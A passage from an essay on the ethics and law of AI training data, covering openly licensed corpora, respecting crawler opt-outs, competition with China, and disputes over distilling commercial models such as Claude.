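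The researchers also compared text quality by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their open text averaged 40.8% across the tests, beating those trained on three earlier collections that aimed to use only open text. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-regarded collection of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7%. The model trained on their open text did worst on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest one reason is a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies, the sort of writing the radio hobbyist does.

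An open licence also isn't quite the same as consent to AI training. StackExchange answers made up about 13% of the text for the first Comma model, and many of the people who wrote them agreed to the licence long before chatbots existed. The researchers accept that people who chose such licences may not have had AI in mind. Many of the licences require credit, and nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the authors whose work the model learned from.

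The 2026 successors don't change this picture much. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on the Common Pile. It scored best among open models of its size but lower than the original Comma, which is much larger. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, whose developers bought a licence for a commercial collection called Genios, so a project of this kind can license text in bulk. But Genios supplied only 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training, and most of the rest was "openly available", which doesn't mean its writers had agreed to its use.

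### What developers lose by respecting refusals

A rule that only makes developers respect refusals takes much less away from them. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had saved before the block, which reduced the collection by 8% of its tokens. They then trained two otherwise identical models, each with 1.5 billion weights, one on the full collection and one on the reduced version.

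Over ten tests, the model trained without sites that had refused averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. The difference is probably noise, because leaving out one word-puzzle test reverses the order, to 41.1% and 41.4%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well, whether or not they had blocked any crawlers, still gave an average of 42.6%.

The model that respected refusals did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims written to mislead it. It also did worse on medical knowledge, because several large medical publishers block crawlers. When the researchers took a model that had trained for longer on permitted text and added the blocked medical pages at the end of training, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. Because there are few of these publishers, they are easy to find but may charge a lot.

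The losses were small partly because refusals don't remove every copy of a publisher's text. The share of documents containing a passage that matched a New York Times article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. If publishers could get those copies removed too, the losses might be larger.

The largest project of this kind is Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions. The first models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, came out in September 2025. The developers also applied refusals to older archives, which removed more text in English than in other languages (*Apertus*, 2025). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes improved versions that keep the same rule.

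All of these projects report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%. The projects ran the test differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Rule for its web text | MMLU score | Closest comparison | Stronger model of its day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' 1.5B model | No sites that refuse | 32.0% | 32.0% (same model, all sites) | None tested |
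| Comma 7B, longer run | Open licences only | 49.8% | 45.8% (Llama 2 7B) | 77.0% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | No sites that refuse | 70.5% | 67.1% (Olmo 3 7B) | 83.7% (Qwen3.5 9B) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | No sites that refuse | 76.5% | 80.1% (Olmo 3.1 32B) | 90.5% (Gemma 4 31B) |

The smaller Apertus model does well against others whose developers publish their data, and follows instructions better than Qwen3.5 9B. But the larger one is far behind the best models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, it scored 32.1%, while Google's smaller Gemma 4 scored 72.1%. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, and open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones.

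Refusals probably explain little of this gap, since they reduced performance only slightly in the controlled experiment. The amount of training is a more likely cause, since the first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than half of Qwen3's 36 trillion. However, Fan and colleagues tested only small models and warn that larger ones might lose more performance.

Apertus also depends indirectly on developers with different standards. Larger models wrote some of the worked reasoning in its training data, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged the answers of the 8B Apertus model in the last stage of Apertus's training. Alibaba hasn't published a full list of Qwen's training data.

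The experiments suggest that newcomers have the means to respect refusals. A group of universities did so, and the filtering needs little more than a list of sites. A duty to get permission first would be a much heavier burden. Openly licensed text was enough to match models about two years old, so a newcomer would need to buy much more text to compete with current models. Carrier and Slater's worry is therefore more convincing about an opt-in rule than an opt-out rule. None of the experiments tested what a developer could build with a large budget for licences.

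### If other countries don't ask

OpenAI and the US government also argue that restricting training on copyrighted work would weaken the United States' position in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI told the government that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That July President Trump said the United States couldn't have a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every article and book, and that China wasn't doing so. The Justice Department also appealed to American dominance in AI in its filing in the OpenAI litigation.

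This argument holds only if a duty to ask would slow American developers considerably. The experiments suggest that an opt-out rule would not slow them much. A fee owed after training, such as a share of revenue, wouldn't deprive developers of any data, though it would leave them less money for chips.

It also assumes that China imposes no such duty. Chinese rules from 2023 bar developers of public AI services from infringing intellectual property when they train, but it is hard to know how strictly officials enforce this. Japan is more clearly permissive, because its copyright law has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019. EFF cites studies showing that research using text mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text, is more common in countries whose law protects it. Those countries may differ in other ways, and the studies concern academic research, not commercial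 chatbots.

Developers can also move their training abroad. In June 2025 Getty dropped its claim over training in a London case against Stability AI, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A country can respond by regulating the models sold there. The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere. Such a rule applies equally to American and Chinese developers in the European market, but doesn't help European developers competing with them elsewhere.

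Switzerland deliberately did the opposite of what OpenAI recommends. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the Apertus team wanted to challenge a "rich get richer" pattern in which large companies gather data with little concern for who owns it. The country had a new public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, and the project didn't have to make a profit. The project produced a useful model, but not one that would reassure a government that wants the most powerful model.

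Even if requiring permission would make a country fall behind in AI, that may not justify dropping the requirement. In 1977 the United States forbade its companies to bribe foreign officials, while German companies could deduct such bribes from their taxable income until 1999. American exporters complained that they were losing contracts. Few people now think Congress should have responded by legalising bribery. The United States instead pressed other countries to adopt the same rule, and many agreed to do so in a 1997 treaty.

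A rival's conduct matters more when restraint achieves nothing unless others join in. If one country's fishing boats stay in port and another's catch everything, the fish stock collapses anyway. Permission rules meant to protect jobs face the same problem, since clients can replace an illustrator with a foreign image generator as easily as with an American one. Rules meant to avoid wronging creators don't, because if an American developer wrongs the hobbyist by copying the answer without consent, it does so whether or not a Chinese developer copies it too.

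If falling behind in AI endangered a country, its government might still be justified in letting developers use work whose owners had refused. But governments pay for the land they take for airbases and the steel in their tanks, so national security is a better argument for a compulsory licence than for free use. China can also make the same argument. If its officials relax their rules because American developers train freely, each country can cite the other as its excuse.

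### Which losses reach the public

Some of the competitive effects matter only to developers. If a licensing rule moved $1 billion of profit from Anthropic to Google, and customers got the same models at the same prices, the public would lose nothing. If a start-up owes creators payment, being unable to afford it gives the start-up no special complaint, just as a restaurant that can't afford to pay its cooks has no right to stay open without paying them.

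The public loses if there are fewer developers to choose from. If a permission rule reduced the number of good chatbots from five to three, and the remaining ones raised their price from $20 to $22 a month, 50 million subscribers would pay an extra $1.2 billion a year. Even someone who accepts the argument from monopoly has to count this loss. Whether prices would rise at all depends on assumptions about clearinghouses and fees that nobody has tested at scale.

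People can also lose because the models get worse. A nurse who uses a chatbot is worse off if it was trained on less material from medical publishers. Craig raises a broader concern, from the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, that developers who avoid copyright problems by training on very old books will build models that mostly reproduce the views of the men who wrote them. The Common Pile partly avoids this problem, because about half of its text dates from 2020 or later. But it is mainly in English and has little everyday writing, so some groups would still be poorly represented.

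Researchers might have to abandon useful work too. EFF argues that scholars who analyse millions of texts can't negotiate with every owner, and Carrier and Slater add that owners may ignore requests that would bring in little money. Lawmakers can prevent much of this harm with an exemption like the one EU law gives research organisations.

They could exempt small developers in the same way, which would protect competition more directly than letting every developer train without asking. As with the small non-profit, an exemption is easier to defend if the objection to training is that it exploits the hobbyist than if the objection is that it takes the hobbyist's property, because the hobbyist isn't responsible for helping a start-up compete with Google.

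## Copying from the AI developers: the dispute over distillation

A start-up that can't license enough good text can also catch up by putting thousands of questions to a leading model and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Most leading developers forbid their customers to use it to build competing models, although they trained their own models largely on work whose authors they hadn't asked for permission. Anyone who objects to one practice but not the other has to explain how they differ.

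### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. For example, a web page with the sentence "the hum usually comes from a dried-out capacitor" shows the student only that the last word is "capacitor". A teacher might give "capacitor" a probability of 90%, "resistor" 6% and "banana" almost zero, so the student also learns that "resistor" is a more plausible mistake than "banana". Training the student lowers −Σ q(x) log p(x), where q(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible next token x and p(x) is the student's.

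Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only the text it produces, but they can collect its answers and train a model on them as they would on any other text. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the researchers ended up with 10,750 examples and used them to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

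Distillation also has uncontroversial uses, such as making smaller, cheaper versions of a developer's own models. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a complaint about three Chinese companies, describes the technique as "widely used and legitimate". A distilled model doesn't gain all the abilities of the model it was trained to imitate, and its developer still needs powerful chips.

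### The accusations and the replies

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models in breach of its terms. According to Claw Times, DeepSeek has said that it built V3, the model underneath R1, from crawled web pages and not from synthetic text by OpenAI's models. It has acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's statements concern the main round of V3's training, but distillation often helps most in later rounds.

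In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese Embassy called them "baseless allegations", as GMA Network reported.

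*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then told US senators about nearly 29 million more exchanges, which it blamed on Alibaba. Alibaba didn't respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese industry researcher, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

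In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, which had just released its Kimi K3 model, of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record by building a leading model in the 15 days since Fable's release (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic had actually launched Fable about five weeks before K3 came out. That is still too little time to build such a model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled answers near the end of training.

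The most formal accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), they also wrote that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data.

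China's Ministry of Commerce had already accused the United States of a double standard in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The day after the agencies' advisory, the ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the charges had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments.

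No court has tested these accusations, and both governments have an interest in the outcome. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that training on American models' answers had become common in Chinese industry. Many of the examples come from openly published papers, which are evidence of distillation but don't show that anyone lied to do it.

It is also unclear how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's overall role in China.

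### How it compares with scraping

| | Scraping a public forum | Distilling a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can read the page | The user often needs an account |
| Terms | The scraper may never have agreed to any | The customer usually agrees not to build a competing model |
| Deception | Some crawlers give false names | Anthropic alleges fraudulent accounts |
| Payment | Usually none | Often the normal price of the answers |
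| Author | A person | Mostly a machine |
| Competition | A chatbot may draw visitors away | The student may take the teacher's customers |

The developers' case is strongest when a distiller has broken terms it agreed to or used deception to get access. Few people read a website's terms, but a rival developer with lawyers knows what it is agreeing to. Opening an account under a false name to get access that would otherwise be refused is wrong, whether or not the distiller trains a model on the answers.

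The contrast is less sharp in practice. Many sites' terms restrict crawling, so scrapers have often ignored stated terms too. And a distiller may not have lied to anyone, since it may have used its own name or collected answers that other people had posted online.

A commentator on Huxiu accuses Anthropic of using the label "distillation attack" for three different complaints: breaking a contract, creating fake accounts and forwarding users' requests without telling them. The commentator suspects that Anthropic wants Congress to ban training on a model's answers altogether. The three complaints need different remedies. Users whose private requests were sent abroad without their knowledge have their own complaint, which would be just as strong if nobody had trained on the answers.

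Creators have a stronger claim to authorship than AI developers. The radio hobbyist chose the words of the forum post, which nobody at Anthropic did for Claude's answer about capacitors. Anthropic's engineers worked hard on the model that produced the answer, but the people whose writing the model learned from also worked hard on that writing.

A distiller often sells the same kind of product as the developer whose model it copies, which helps the developer's case. ROSS also trained on a competitor's material, Westlaw's headnotes, and lost in court, but people wrote those headnotes, whereas a model generates the text that a distiller trains on.

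Payment matters less than it seems to, because the price covers ordinary use, much as a cinema ticket doesn't include the right to film the screen. A distiller could still say that it paid for the answers, whereas the hobbyist got nothing. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $240,000.

### What the law protects

The fullest legal study, Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), concludes that developers probably own no copyright in their models' answers, because US copyright requires a human author. A user who shapes or edits an answer may own part of the result. OpenAI's terms give the user whatever rights exist in an answer but forbid using it to develop competing models.

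Developers must therefore rely mainly on contracts. Most US courts will enforce terms that a customer clicked to accept. But a contract binds only the people who made it. If a customer posts Claude's answers on a forum and a distiller copies them from there, the distiller has not agreed to Anthropic's terms.

The contract may fail even against a customer. Copyright law sometimes preempts contracts that would in effect create a copyright where none exists, and appeals courts disagree about when. In 1996 one court upheld a licence that forbade commercial use of a telephone database, although nobody owned the listings. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think distillation closely resembles the Genius case, and that Alsup's reasoning in *X v. Bright Data* would also defeat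 the developers' claims.

When Henderson and Lemley were writing, developers had suspended accounts but none had asked a court to enforce these terms. A claim about false accounts might be more likely to succeed, because it concerns the lie rather than the copying. Henderson and Lemley expect computer hacking law to give developers only limited help.

### The ban on building rivals

The terms often prohibit more than distillation. The Anthropic terms that Henderson and Lemley quote barred customers from using the service to develop any competing product. Taken literally, these terms would prohibit a start-up from asking Claude to find a bug in its chatbot's code, even if the start-up never trained on Claude's output.

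US law generally lets a company turn customers away, but courts are more suspicious when a company serves customers only if they promise not to compete. In 1990 an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in some software because the owner's licence barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years. That case concerned copyright misuse, which may not apply if an AI developer has no copyright, but Henderson and Lemley think a similar objection could be made under antitrust law.

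One supplier's restrictive terms do little harm if customers can switch to another, but a newcomer can't escape a rule that all the best suppliers share. Henderson and Lemley list eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose terms restricted competition or training on outputs. Open-weight models help somewhat, and Meta dropped its ban on using outputs to train other models with Llama 3.1.

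Developers can reply that without some protection nobody would pay to build the first model. If one developer spends $1 billion and a rival can match the result for $10 million, the first will struggle to recover its money. This argument is serious, but it is weaker to the extent that distillation can't reproduce the whole model. Novelists make the same argument about their books. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses having the law void problematic terms. This could remove a general ban on competing while leaving developers free to act against fraud.

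### Whether hypocrites can complain

SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson’s “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use”* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley, who see "a certain hypocrisy" in calling training on the public's data fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same. The charge seems fair against any developer that defends its own training on the work of people who objected.

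The Chinese ministry's version of this argument is weaker. The ministry points out that American companies distil Chinese models, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so a company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission.

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes ways of answering someone who condemns you. You can deny that you did it or that it was wrong. You can also say that the critic is in no position to condemn you, because they have done the same thing or share responsibility for what you did. This last answer may silence the critic, but it doesn't show that you did nothing wrong.

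In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018), Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that hypocrites lose their standing to blame others. They think this standing rests on the moral equality of persons. Hypocrites are disposed to blame others for breaking a rule but not themselves, without a good reason for the difference. In doing so they reject the equality that gave them standing, so they lose their standing to blame others for breaking that particular rule. People who blame themselves as readily as others keep theirs.

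Whether a developer can fairly complain about distillation depends on which rule it accuses the distiller of breaking. A developer that scraped sites that had refused permission is badly placed to accuse a distiller of training on people's work against their wishes. It can still complain that the distiller lied to get access, unless it has done that too. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is weak evidence that it holds itself to the rules, because companies often settle lawsuits without accepting blame.

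A developer with no standing to complain about distillation may still have been wronged by it. A burglar whose own house is burgled shouldn't lecture the intruder about property, but the intruder has wronged the burglar, and the neighbours can say so. Similarly, a developer that paid for all its data could object to distillation by fraud even if Anthropic couldn't. If a developer did forfeit anything by wronging creators, that wouldn't help the distiller much, because it would presumably be owed to the creators.

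The charge of hypocrisy also doesn't rebut the argument that distillation is dangerous. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. If that is true, it matters to everyone, however Anthropic got its own data. But an equally capable model that a developer built from its own data without safeguards would be just as dangerous, so the warning supports rules about dangerous models more than a ban on copying. Henderson and Lemley would likewise rather have legislatures restrict harmful uses than leave those restrictions to companies' terms.

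### Unclean hands

The legal doctrine of "unclean hands", which resembles the loss of standing, lets a judge refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the matter they are suing over. In *Keystone Driller v. General Excavator* (1933), a company had won a patent case after paying a man to conceal evidence that might have defeated its patent. It then used that victory in suits against other firms, and the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of those suits.

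The doctrine applies only when the misconduct relates directly to the claim, so a judge won't refuse to help a company just because it is generally disreputable. It traditionally blocks injunctions and similar orders but not damages, though some states, including California, apply it more widely. A defendant who succeeds with this defense hasn't shown that their own conduct was lawful.

If Anthropic sued a distiller for breach of contract, the distiller might cite Anthropic's piracy of books as a defence. A judge would probably answer that the piracy wronged novelists and had little to do with the contract. The defence would be stronger if Anthropic had lied to the distiller while making the contract. Scraping is an even weaker basis for the defence than piracy where courts have held that the training was fair use, because there may then have been no misconduct.

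### Applying the four views

The view that learning needs no permission gives developers the least help against distillation. It lets other models learn from Claude's answers for the same reason that it lets a model learn from the hobbyist's post. Perault's limit on what a site's terms can forbid would presumably apply to developers' terms too. Someone who holds this view can still condemn distillers who lie to get access, but can't easily condemn the learning itself. Lemley, for example, co-wrote *Fair Learning*, which defends training on copyrighted work, and he also doubts that developers can stop others from training on their models' answers.

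A developer might reply that the hobbyist published explanations for anyone to read, while Claude's answers are available only under certain conditions. Private teachers can also choose their pupils and set their fees, but it would be strange if a piano teacher could stop former pupils from ever giving lessons.

Different arguments that training without consent wrongs creators can lead to different conclusions about distillation. On Goetze's account, a developer who trains on work without consent is like a baker who uses stolen grain, and someone who distills the developer's model is like a person who takes the cake. Taking the cake wrongs the farmers again and may also wrong the baker, who worked on it, so both scraping and distillation are wrong on this account.

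McIntyre's argument from galleries is the most useful to developers. A developer controls its own servers and has posted a clear notice forbidding distillation, whereas many forums have posted no notice against scraping. One can therefore consistently allow scraping of those forums and condemn distillation. But a developer that relies on this argument has to obey robots.txt files, and it can't object to others training on answers that its customers have already posted elsewhere.

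Someone who objects to training because it exploits creators can consistently condemn scraping and be much less troubled by distillation. A hobbyist whose work was scraped couldn't bargain with the developers and may not have known about them. Anthropic sets its own prices, chooses its customers and employs lawyers, so a distiller usually isn't exploiting a weaker party.

Someone who thinks developers may use the hobbyist's post without permission if they pay for it can still let Anthropic refuse to sell Claude's answers to rivals for distillation. The main reason for denying creators a veto was that nobody can negotiate with millions of them, but rivals can negotiate with Anthropic because it is one company. Supporters of compulsory payment should probably also want part of any distillation fee to reach creators, since the hobbyist's advice may have helped to produce Claude's answers.

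The argument from monopoly could justify both restricting developers and permitting distillation, because both rest on disregarding the same company's losses. The Chinese ministry and the Global Times accuse American companies of seeking or protecting monopolies. But the US agencies allege that the distillers used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four competing companies, so no single developer was their only source. Even if Anthropic were a monopolist, disregarding its losses wouldn't permit anyone to deceive it. Nozick's limit on the owner of the only water hole would at most require Anthropic to offer access on fair terms.

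### Whether the distiller's size matters

In 2023 a small team at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca, using Meta's Llama and answers from an OpenAI model. The team allowed only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade building competing models. If the Stanford team and Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China, had broken the same promise to a developer or told it the same lie, they would have wronged it in the same way, though Alibaba would probably have taken more of its customers.

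A small distiller may have a better excuse than a large one. A university team that can't afford to train a large model might have no other way to study one, and Henderson and Lemley worry that broad terms of use discourage honest research. Alibaba, by contrast, can pay people to write examples or train on a larger scale itself.

The argument from monopoly is also awkward to use in defense of a large distiller, which may itself be a dominant firm. China's competition regulator fined Alibaba in 2021 for abusing its dominance in online retail. Suppose Anthropic loses 10 from distillation, Alibaba gains 8 and the public gains 1. Counting all three in full gives a net loss of 1, while ignoring only Anthropic's loss gives a net gain of 9. But anyone who disregards dominant firms' interests in every market they enter must also ignore Alibaba's gain, which leaves only the public's gain of 1.
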